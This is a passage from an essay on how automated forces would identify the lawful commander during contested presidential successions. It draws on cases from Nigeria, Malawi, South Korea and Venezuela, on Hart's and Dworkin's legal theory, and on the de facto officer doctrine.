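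For anything more forceful, engineers could make the authority expire after a fixed time instead of lasting until a successor is recognized. A local commander might control a fleet of armed drones for twelve hours after contact fails. The drones would then land and stay on the ground until a successor is certified. But an enemy who knew the limit could jam the link and wait it out. That weakness would be hard to accept in a nuclear deterrent, which may be why the published plans for retaliation contain no such deadline.

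## Can the law settle a dispute between rival claimants?

No American vice president has invoked Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, so the evidence on contested transfers of power has to come from abroad. Nigeria, Malawi, South Korea and Venezuela have written rules for a president who is absent, disabled, dead or suspended, and in each country officials have disagreed about who held the president's powers. A program like holder(t) that encoded each country's constitution would have handled some of these disputes well and others badly.

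### Nigeria: 78 days without a letter

President Umaru Yar'Adua of Nigeria entered a hospital in Saudi Arabia on 23 November 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *Nigeria acting president should address abuses* (2010). Section 145 of Nigeria's constitution worked much like Section 3 of the 25th Amendment. It made the vice president acting president whenever the president sent the leaders of both houses "a written declaration" that he was going on vacation or was unable to do his job (quoted in Emmanuel Aziken's *Presidential Succession*, in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, 2010). Yar'Adua sent no declaration. The cabinet could also declare him incapacitated, but it refused even to send doctors to examine him, according to a news report reposted by the blog felixglobal (2010).

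On 13 January 2010 a Nigerian federal judge ruled that Vice President Goodluck Jonathan could exercise executive powers while President Yar'Adua was away, but refused to order that he be sworn in as acting president without a formal transfer (JURIST's *Nigeria court rules VP may take executive powers in president's absence* (2010)). Later that month the same court rejected a suit by the Nigerian Bar Association and held that Yar'Adua didn't have to hand over his powers (JURIST's *Nigeria court rules president not required to transfer power to VP* (2010)). Jonathan could now do the president's work without being acting president, and none of holder(t)'s six states covers that situation.

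On 9 February, both houses of the legislature instead resolved that Jonathan would discharge the functions of the president and "commander in chief of the armed forces" (Stearns 2010, *Nigerian Lawmakers Name Acting President*). Yar'Adua had told the BBC in a telephone interview on 12 January that he was ill and under treatment, and Senate President David Mark called the interview "as good as the letter envisaged by the constitution" (USAfrica, *Nigeria's parliament "hands presidential power" to VP Jonathan*). According to Brookings (2016), senior legislators cited a "doctrine of necessity", which nobody had invoked in Nigeria before, and the cabinet then confirmed the decision. The president of the bar association, whose members had wanted a transfer, objected that the constitution didn't support this one.

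A program holding the original section 145 would have named Yar'Adua as commander on the first day, on the day of the interview and after the vote. The section required a written declaration to the two presiding officers, and he had given only a broadcast interview. That result follows the better reading of the words, but it would have left the armed forces under a man the country had heard from once in 78 days. A machine relying on certificates would have accepted the joint resolution only if its register listed the legislature as a signer, and an engineer following the constitution at the time would have had no reason to list it. An AI interpreting the law could have reached either result, depending on how much weight it gave to the purpose of the written declaration.

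The letter may have existed. Oyedokun reports in *Jonathan* that Jonathan has since said an aide withheld it. If so, Yar'Adua had made the decision the constitution required, and one aide stopped it from taking effect.

Yar'Adua returned to Nigeria in late February, but Jonathan remained acting president, according to an American embassy cable published in Scoop's *Goodluck Jonathan Remains Acting President of Nigeria*. This is consistent with section 145, under which only a second written declaration ends an acting presidency.

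In July 2010 Nigeria's National Assembly amended the section through the *Constitution of the Federal Republic of Nigeria (First Alteration) Act, 2010*. Under the Act, if a president is unable to send the declaration or fails to send it within 21 days, a simple majority in each house makes the vice president acting president. If the 21 days had started on 23 November, the legislature could have used this power from 14 December, eight weeks before it acted. A program could apply most of the new rule with a calendar and two vote totals. But the text doesn't specify when the 21 days begin, so if a president gradually disappears from public view, someone has to decide when he became unable to serve. The text also sets no deadline for the vote.

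Lawmakers had known about the gap since at least June 2009, when Senator George Sekibo introduced a bill to let the vice president take over without a letter. Senate leaders let it drop after the first reading, perhaps to avoid offending a president already in poor health. The bill covered a president who was ill "for a period not exceeding 48 hours", so a program that applied it literally would have transferred power for a short illness but not for a long one.

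### Malawi: a clear text and a hidden death

President Bingu wa Mutharika collapsed and died on 5 April 2012. Under section 83(4) of the *Malawi constitution*, the vice president fills a vacant presidency for the rest of the term. The vice president was Joyce Banda, whom the ruling party had expelled in 2010 and who had since founded her own party.

The fullest account comes from Malawi's Commission of Inquiry, in its *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into Circumstances of the Death* (2013). Doctors told senior officials at the hospital by about 2:30 that afternoon that President Mutharika was dead. Ministers looked for a way to keep Vice President Banda from succeeding him and settled on section 85, which lets the cabinet elect an acting president from its own members if the presidency and vice presidency are both vacant. They argued that Banda had lost her claim by forming an opposition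 party. Attorney General Maxon Mbendera told them that section 85 didn't apply, because the vice presidency was not vacant. One of Mbendera's lawyers pointed out that Mutharika had also left the party that got him elected, and that nobody had asked a court about it.

The ministers still had court papers drawn up. The draft order would have barred Banda's swearing-in and allowed the cabinet to elect an acting president at once. A full hearing would have followed within five to seven days. The ministers intended to choose the dead president's brother, Foreign Minister Peter Mutharika. Meanwhile, officials hid the death. State House announced that the president was ill, and an air ambulance flew his body to South Africa under the name Daniel Phiri.

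The lie mattered legally because death and illness transfer power differently. If the president dies, the vice president takes office automatically. If the president is ill, section 87 transfers the powers only after independent doctors certify the illness, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet sign a declaration, and the vice president delivers it to the Speaker. A hostile cabinet could refuse to sign. On the evening of 5 April, a program would have identified the dead man as president if given State House's announcement, and Banda if given the doctors' report.

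A carelessly written program could have failed even if it had recorded Mutharika's death. Under section 81(4), a president holds office until a successor "is sworn in", and a program that applied those words literally would have kept him in command for two days after he died. The Commission of Inquiry reads section 83(4) as giving the vice president the office immediately, which is surely what the drafters meant.

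Section 87 has a worse gap. If a president declares that he has recovered, the National Assembly can vote to restore him or to keep the vice president in charge. Either outcome takes a two-thirds vote, and the section has no rule for when neither side gets one. A later clause makes the office vacant after twelve months without a finding of recovery, which suggests that the vice president would stay in charge. The American rule avoids this gap by returning power to the president unless two-thirds vote to keep the vice president in charge.

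No court decided the dispute. Close to midnight on 6 April, six ministers went on state television and declared Banda ineligible. The next morning Mbendera said he would resign rather than take the case to court, and a private lawyer also refused it. The government announced the death at 8 a.m. The chief justice kept away from Banda because he had heard that someone might contest her right to succeed, and the army commander testified that the head of the police had said she wasn't commander in chief. That afternoon the cabinet met under Banda and reversed itself, and the chief justice swore her in about 50 hours after the doctors' report. The Commission of Inquiry found that the army was the first state institution to formally recognize Banda, and that this led the others to accept the constitutional order.

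Banda appointed the commission, which is some reason for caution. But its reading of the constitution matches the advice Mbendera gave before anyone knew who would win, and the commission heard 123 witnesses, including the ministers who opposed her.

The commission's evidence points to a problem for a system based on certificates. Bright Msaka, the head of the civil service, testified that on the afternoon of 6 April he drafted a statement for Banda to read as vice president. That night he joined the group drafting the ministers' statement against her. A machine programmed to accept his signature might have received two genuine statements that day, which the commission found contradicted each other.

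### South Korea: 151 votes or 200

South Korea's dispute was over how many votes the National Assembly needed to impeach an acting president. The Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol on 14 December 2024, which suspended him, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president. Thirteen days later the Assembly impeached Han too, and Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok took over, as I-CONnect's *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea* recounts.

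Of the Assembly's 300 members, 192 voted to impeach Han. The constitution requires two-thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes, to impeach a president, but only a simple majority of 151 to impeach a prime minister or another Cabinet member. The outcome therefore depended on whether Han counted as a president or a prime minister (The Korea Times, 2024). The argument for 200 is that he was doing a president's job, and that a bare majority could otherwise remove one acting president after another. The argument for 151 is that he still held only a prime minister's office.

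On 27 December, a program using the lower threshold of 151 votes would have named Choi as acting president, and one using the higher threshold would have named Han. Both programs would have been very simple, and neither would have shown an error. The Speaker applied the lower threshold, so officials treated Choi as acting president from that day, and members of Yoon's party took the question to the Constitutional Court.

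The court dismissed Han's impeachment 87 days later, on 24 March 2025, which immediately made him acting president again (Sexton (2025), in *South Korean court dismisses impeachment of PM Han Duck-soo*). But six of the eight justices agreed that 151 votes had been enough, according to The Korea Times (2025). Choi had therefore been the lawful acting president for those 87 days, even though the charges against Han failed. On 10 April the court voted six to two to dismiss a case that 108 lawmakers had brought against the Speaker over the threshold (Lokmat Times' *South Korean Court rules quorum in impeachment motion of acting President Han* (2025)). Asia Business Daily's *Ruling on Opposition's 'Korea Impeachment Quorum' Jurisdiction Dispute, 6 to 2 'Dismissed'* reports that the two dissenters thought such an exceptional situation had called for more debate before the vote.

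Of these cases, this one gives the most support to people who expect law to settle such disputes. One official gave a clear provisional answer on the first day, and a court that could bind everyone reviewed it, but the process still took almost three months.

### Venezuela: two kinds of absence, then a third

Venezuela's constitution recognizes two kinds of presidential absence, temporary and absolute, according to Caracas Chronicles' *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent* (2026). In a temporary absence, the vice president fills in for 90 days, and the National Assembly can extend this by up to 90 more. In an absolute absence during the first four years of a term, the vice president takes charge and the country must elect a new president within 30 days. If a president-elect's absolute absence begins before they take office, the head of the National Assembly takes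 charge instead.

In January 2019, two men claimed the Venezuelan presidency in a dispute over whether the rule for an absent president-elect applied. Nicolás Maduro took the oath for a second term on 10 January. The opposition, which controlled the Assembly, considered his 2018 reelection illegitimate and argued that the country therefore had no elected president to take office. It applied the rule by analogy, and on 23 January the Assembly's head, Juan Guaidó, declared himself interim president. Maduro's side answered that he had won the election, had taken the oath and was not absent.

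Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal backed Maduro, but the opposition didn't regard its judges as independent, and dozens of foreign governments recognized Guaidó. No institution had the trust of both sides. The rival presidency ended only after opposition legislators voted in December 2022 to dissolve it. When the dispute began, a program would have identified Maduro as president if its log recorded the 2018 election as valid, and Guaidó if it didn't. The constitution's clauses on presidential absence could not settle whether the election was valid.

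American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him out of the country. Within hours the tribunal's Constitutional Chamber, acting on its own initiative, ruled that this was a "forced absence" and made Vice President Delcy Rodríguez acting president, according to I-CONnect's *Constitutional authoritarian populism in Venezuela after Maduro*. The constitution contains no such category. Infobae's *El chavismo dejó de identificar a Delcy Rodríguez como "encargada"* (2026) reports that the government says it didn't declare an absolute absence because foreign military intervention isn't on the constitution's list of causes. Caracas Chronicles argues that the list isn't exhaustive.

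The vice president took charge whether the absence was temporary, absolute or forced, so any competent program would have named Rodríguez on the first day. How the absence was classified determined how long she could stay. A temporary absence can't last more than 180 days. MercoPress' *A seis meses de la captura de Maduro, vence el mandato interino* (2026) counted that period as ending on 3 July, though a strict count gives 2 July. An election should then have followed within 30 days.

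Infobae reported in August that official statements had begun to drop "(e)", short for *encargada* ("acting"), from Delcy Rodríguez's title. Jurists quoted in Lombardi's *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela* held that she had to leave office once the 180 days were up. In early September, neither she nor Donald Trump considered an election viable in the near future (Aristegui Noticias, *¿Habrá elecciones en Venezuela?*, 2026).

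A program could have detected the missed deadline but would probably have kept returning her name, because the law gave command to no one else. The constitution leaves the vice president in charge until a newly elected president takes office, and nobody had been able to vote for one.

### Authority that rests on acceptance

Malawi's text was clear, but its officials still spent two days deciding whether to follow it. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart offers an explanation in *The Concept of Law* for why no text is enough by itself. A statute is valid because a constitution lets a legislature pass it, but something must also make the constitution law. Hart argued that this is a rule of recognition, the shared standard that judges and other officials actually use to identify the law. No higher law makes this rule valid. It exists because officials accept it, treat it as binding and criticize colleagues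 who depart from it.

In one of Hart's examples, a king called Rex dies after a long reign, and his son, Rex II, gives his first order. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying Rex II, so habit can't explain why that order is already law. It is law because people had already accepted a rule that the eldest son succeeds. This is encouraging for automated forces in ordinary cases. If an American president dies and nobody disputes the vice president's title, a machine can safely apply the succession rule within a second of learning of the death, because officials accepted that rule long ago.

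The difficulty comes when officials disagree about the rule itself. Hart noticed that courts sometimes decide such questions without clear authority, and gain it afterwards because everyone accepts the decision. Nigeria's legislature did something similar on 9 February 2010, when it named Jonathan acting president although no rule gave it that power. The cabinet confirmed the decision, and a constitutional amendment later gave the legislature the power for the future. On Hart's account, whether Jonathan was commander in chief that evening depended partly on what other officials did next, so a machine that had to act then couldn't have looked up the answer.

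Such machines could apply the old text, wait for officials to agree, or predict what officials would accept. Prediction is the riskiest, because the machines' choice of whom to obey could influence the officials whose decision they were predicting. The machines' obedience would not itself be acceptance in Hart's sense, since a thousand drones following Jonathan would have shown only how someone had programmed them.

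Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought the law usually has an answer even in hard cases where officials disagree. He thought a judge should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the legal system's past decisions. If he was right, an AI could in principle find the lawful commander on the first day. But the answer would settle the dispute only if officials were willing to follow it. In Malawi, the attorney general repeatedly gave the ministers the correct answer, but they kept preparing to elect somebody else.

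### When a wrongly seated official's acts still count

If a machine carries out orders from the wrong claimant, the law can sometimes limit the damage afterwards. Under the de facto officer doctrine, which English and American courts developed, an official's acts can stand even if the official's appointment or election later proves defective. The doctrine protects people who relied on those acts, such as a couple married by a registrar whose appointment was flawed. It covers officials who have what lawyers call color of title, such as an election certificate or a vote that looked valid, but not someone who simply starts giving orders.

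The US Supreme Court has limited the de facto officer doctrine. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), it held that nobody can be a de facto officer if the office doesn't lawfully exist. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), it refused to use the doctrine to uphold a judgment by improperly appointed military judges, because the defendant had objected in time.

South Korea shows where the doctrine would be useful. If the Constitutional Court had decided that impeaching Han took 200 votes, Choi would have spent 87 days in a position that wasn't his. But he had taken over because of an Assembly vote, and nobody else was exercising the president's powers, so a court could reasonably have let his appointments and orders stand.

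Venezuelan lawyers are arguing over the same problem. *Transición, ilegitimidad y continuidad administrativa* (Sarmiento Sosa, 2026) describes the legal conflict that arises when a contested authority goes on governing during a transition. The opposite principle, that all usurped authority is ineffective, appears in the headline of Barráez's (2026) interview with retired colonel Ángel Alberto Bellorín, *Un coronel retirado afirma que la crisis venezolana solo puede resolverse con elecciones libres*. The phrase comes from article 138 of Venezuela's constitution, which adds that a usurper's acts are void. Applied strictly, the article would undo everything an unlawful government had done, including pension payments and marriage registrations.

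The de facto officer doctrine is of limited use to automated forces because it applies retroactively. A judge can use it on Friday to uphold an order given on Monday, but a machine can't use it on Monday to determine whom to obey. The doctrine also gives little help when two people with plausible titles act at the same time, since courts have traditionally allowed only one de facto officer for each office. And it suits administrative acts better than the use of force, because a court can uphold or cancel a promotion, a contract or a squadron's move to another base, but can't reverse a missile strike.

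Engineers could borrow that distinction. During a dispute, a machine might accept orders from whoever visibly occupies the office if a court could later reverse them, and refuse all other orders until the dispute is over. This would favor whoever gets into the office first. If a Malawian court had granted the ministers' draft order on 7 April, Peter Mutharika would have had color of title by that afternoon.

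### Which disputes better drafting would have ended

| Dispute | Time to a decision | Program's answer on the first day | Would clearer wording have ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2009–10 | 78 days | Yar'Adua | Largely, with a way to act when no letter comes |
| Malawi, 2012 | About 2 days | Banda, or the dead president if the log held only the official statement | No, because the rule was already clear |
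| South Korea, 2024–25 | 87 days | Choi with a threshold of 151, Han with 200 | Yes, with one sentence on acting presidents |
| Venezuela, 2019 | Almost 4 years | Maduro or Guaidó, depending on the log's entry for the 2018 election | No |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Hours for the name; the election was still open in September | Rodríguez | Not needed for the name, and doubtful for the deadline |

Drafters could have prevented the disputes in South Korea and Nigeria, because most of those involved were willing to follow a rule if they could find one. The doubt in the United States about acting secretaries' signatures is similar.

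In Malawi the problem was dishonesty. A differently drafted law might have helped, for example by requiring the hospital to report a president's death directly to the Speaker and the chief justice. The Commission of Inquiry instead recommended that the Office of the President and Cabinet announce a death promptly, which leaves the duty with the office that had issued the false statement.

Venezuela is the hardest case for the view that precise wording can settle a dispute. If the constitution had listed capture by a foreign power as an absolute absence, the government would have lost its stated reason for avoiding an election. But judges who were prepared to add a category to the constitution might have found another way around it. The 30-day limit for holding an election has not been strictly followed even in calmer times. The 2013 election after Hugo Chávez's death, which Infobae cites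 as an example of the rule at work, took place 40 days after the government announced that he had died.

The US Twenty-Fifth Amendment leaves a four-day gap in which a president and a vice president could both claim command. Clearer wording would settle the dispute between officials who wanted to obey the law, but a president determined to keep command could ignore the law, as Malawi's ministers did.

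### What evidence would decide between the three answers

Five disputes in four countries are a small sample, and a skewed one, because quiet successions attract little attention. The most useful evidence would be a list of every president or prime minister in roughly the past fifty years who died, fell seriously ill, was suspended or disappeared from view. Researchers could then work out how often the text of the law alone would have identified the right person on the first day. If the figure were 98 percent, the argument for code would look strong, though the remaining cases would need some other arrangement.

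Coders would also have to agree. Several teams could each write a program from the same constitution, without knowing how the crisis ended. If half the teams chose 151 for South Korea and half chose 200, that would confirm a gap in the text.

Evidence that certified determinations work would have to show that officials make them quickly and honestly. The South Korean Speaker gave an answer the same day, and six of eight justices later upheld the threshold he had used. Nigeria's cabinet avoided giving an answer for weeks, and Malawi's officials gave a false one. Drills can measure how fast officials sign a determination, but not whether they would lie to keep a rival out of office.

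Testing an AI's interpretation of succession law requires a new dispute, because current models have probably read how the old ones ended. Researchers could give a model the constitution and the facts known on the first day, record its answer, and compare it with what the courts and officials later decided. Venezuela in January 2026 would have been a useful test. A model following the text would have rejected "forced absence", a category the constitution doesn't contain, while a model predicting the court's decision would have had to foresee it. Both would have named Rodríguez, so the test would also have to score their reasons and how long they said her mandate would last.

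All of these tests need a standard for the right answer, and the three camps may not agree on one. A program that kept naming Yar'Adua as commander after 9 February 2010 would follow the constitution as written but contradict the legislature and the cabinet. Whether that is an error depends on whether the constitution's text or officials' acceptance decides who commands, and researchers would have to choose between the two before they saw the results.
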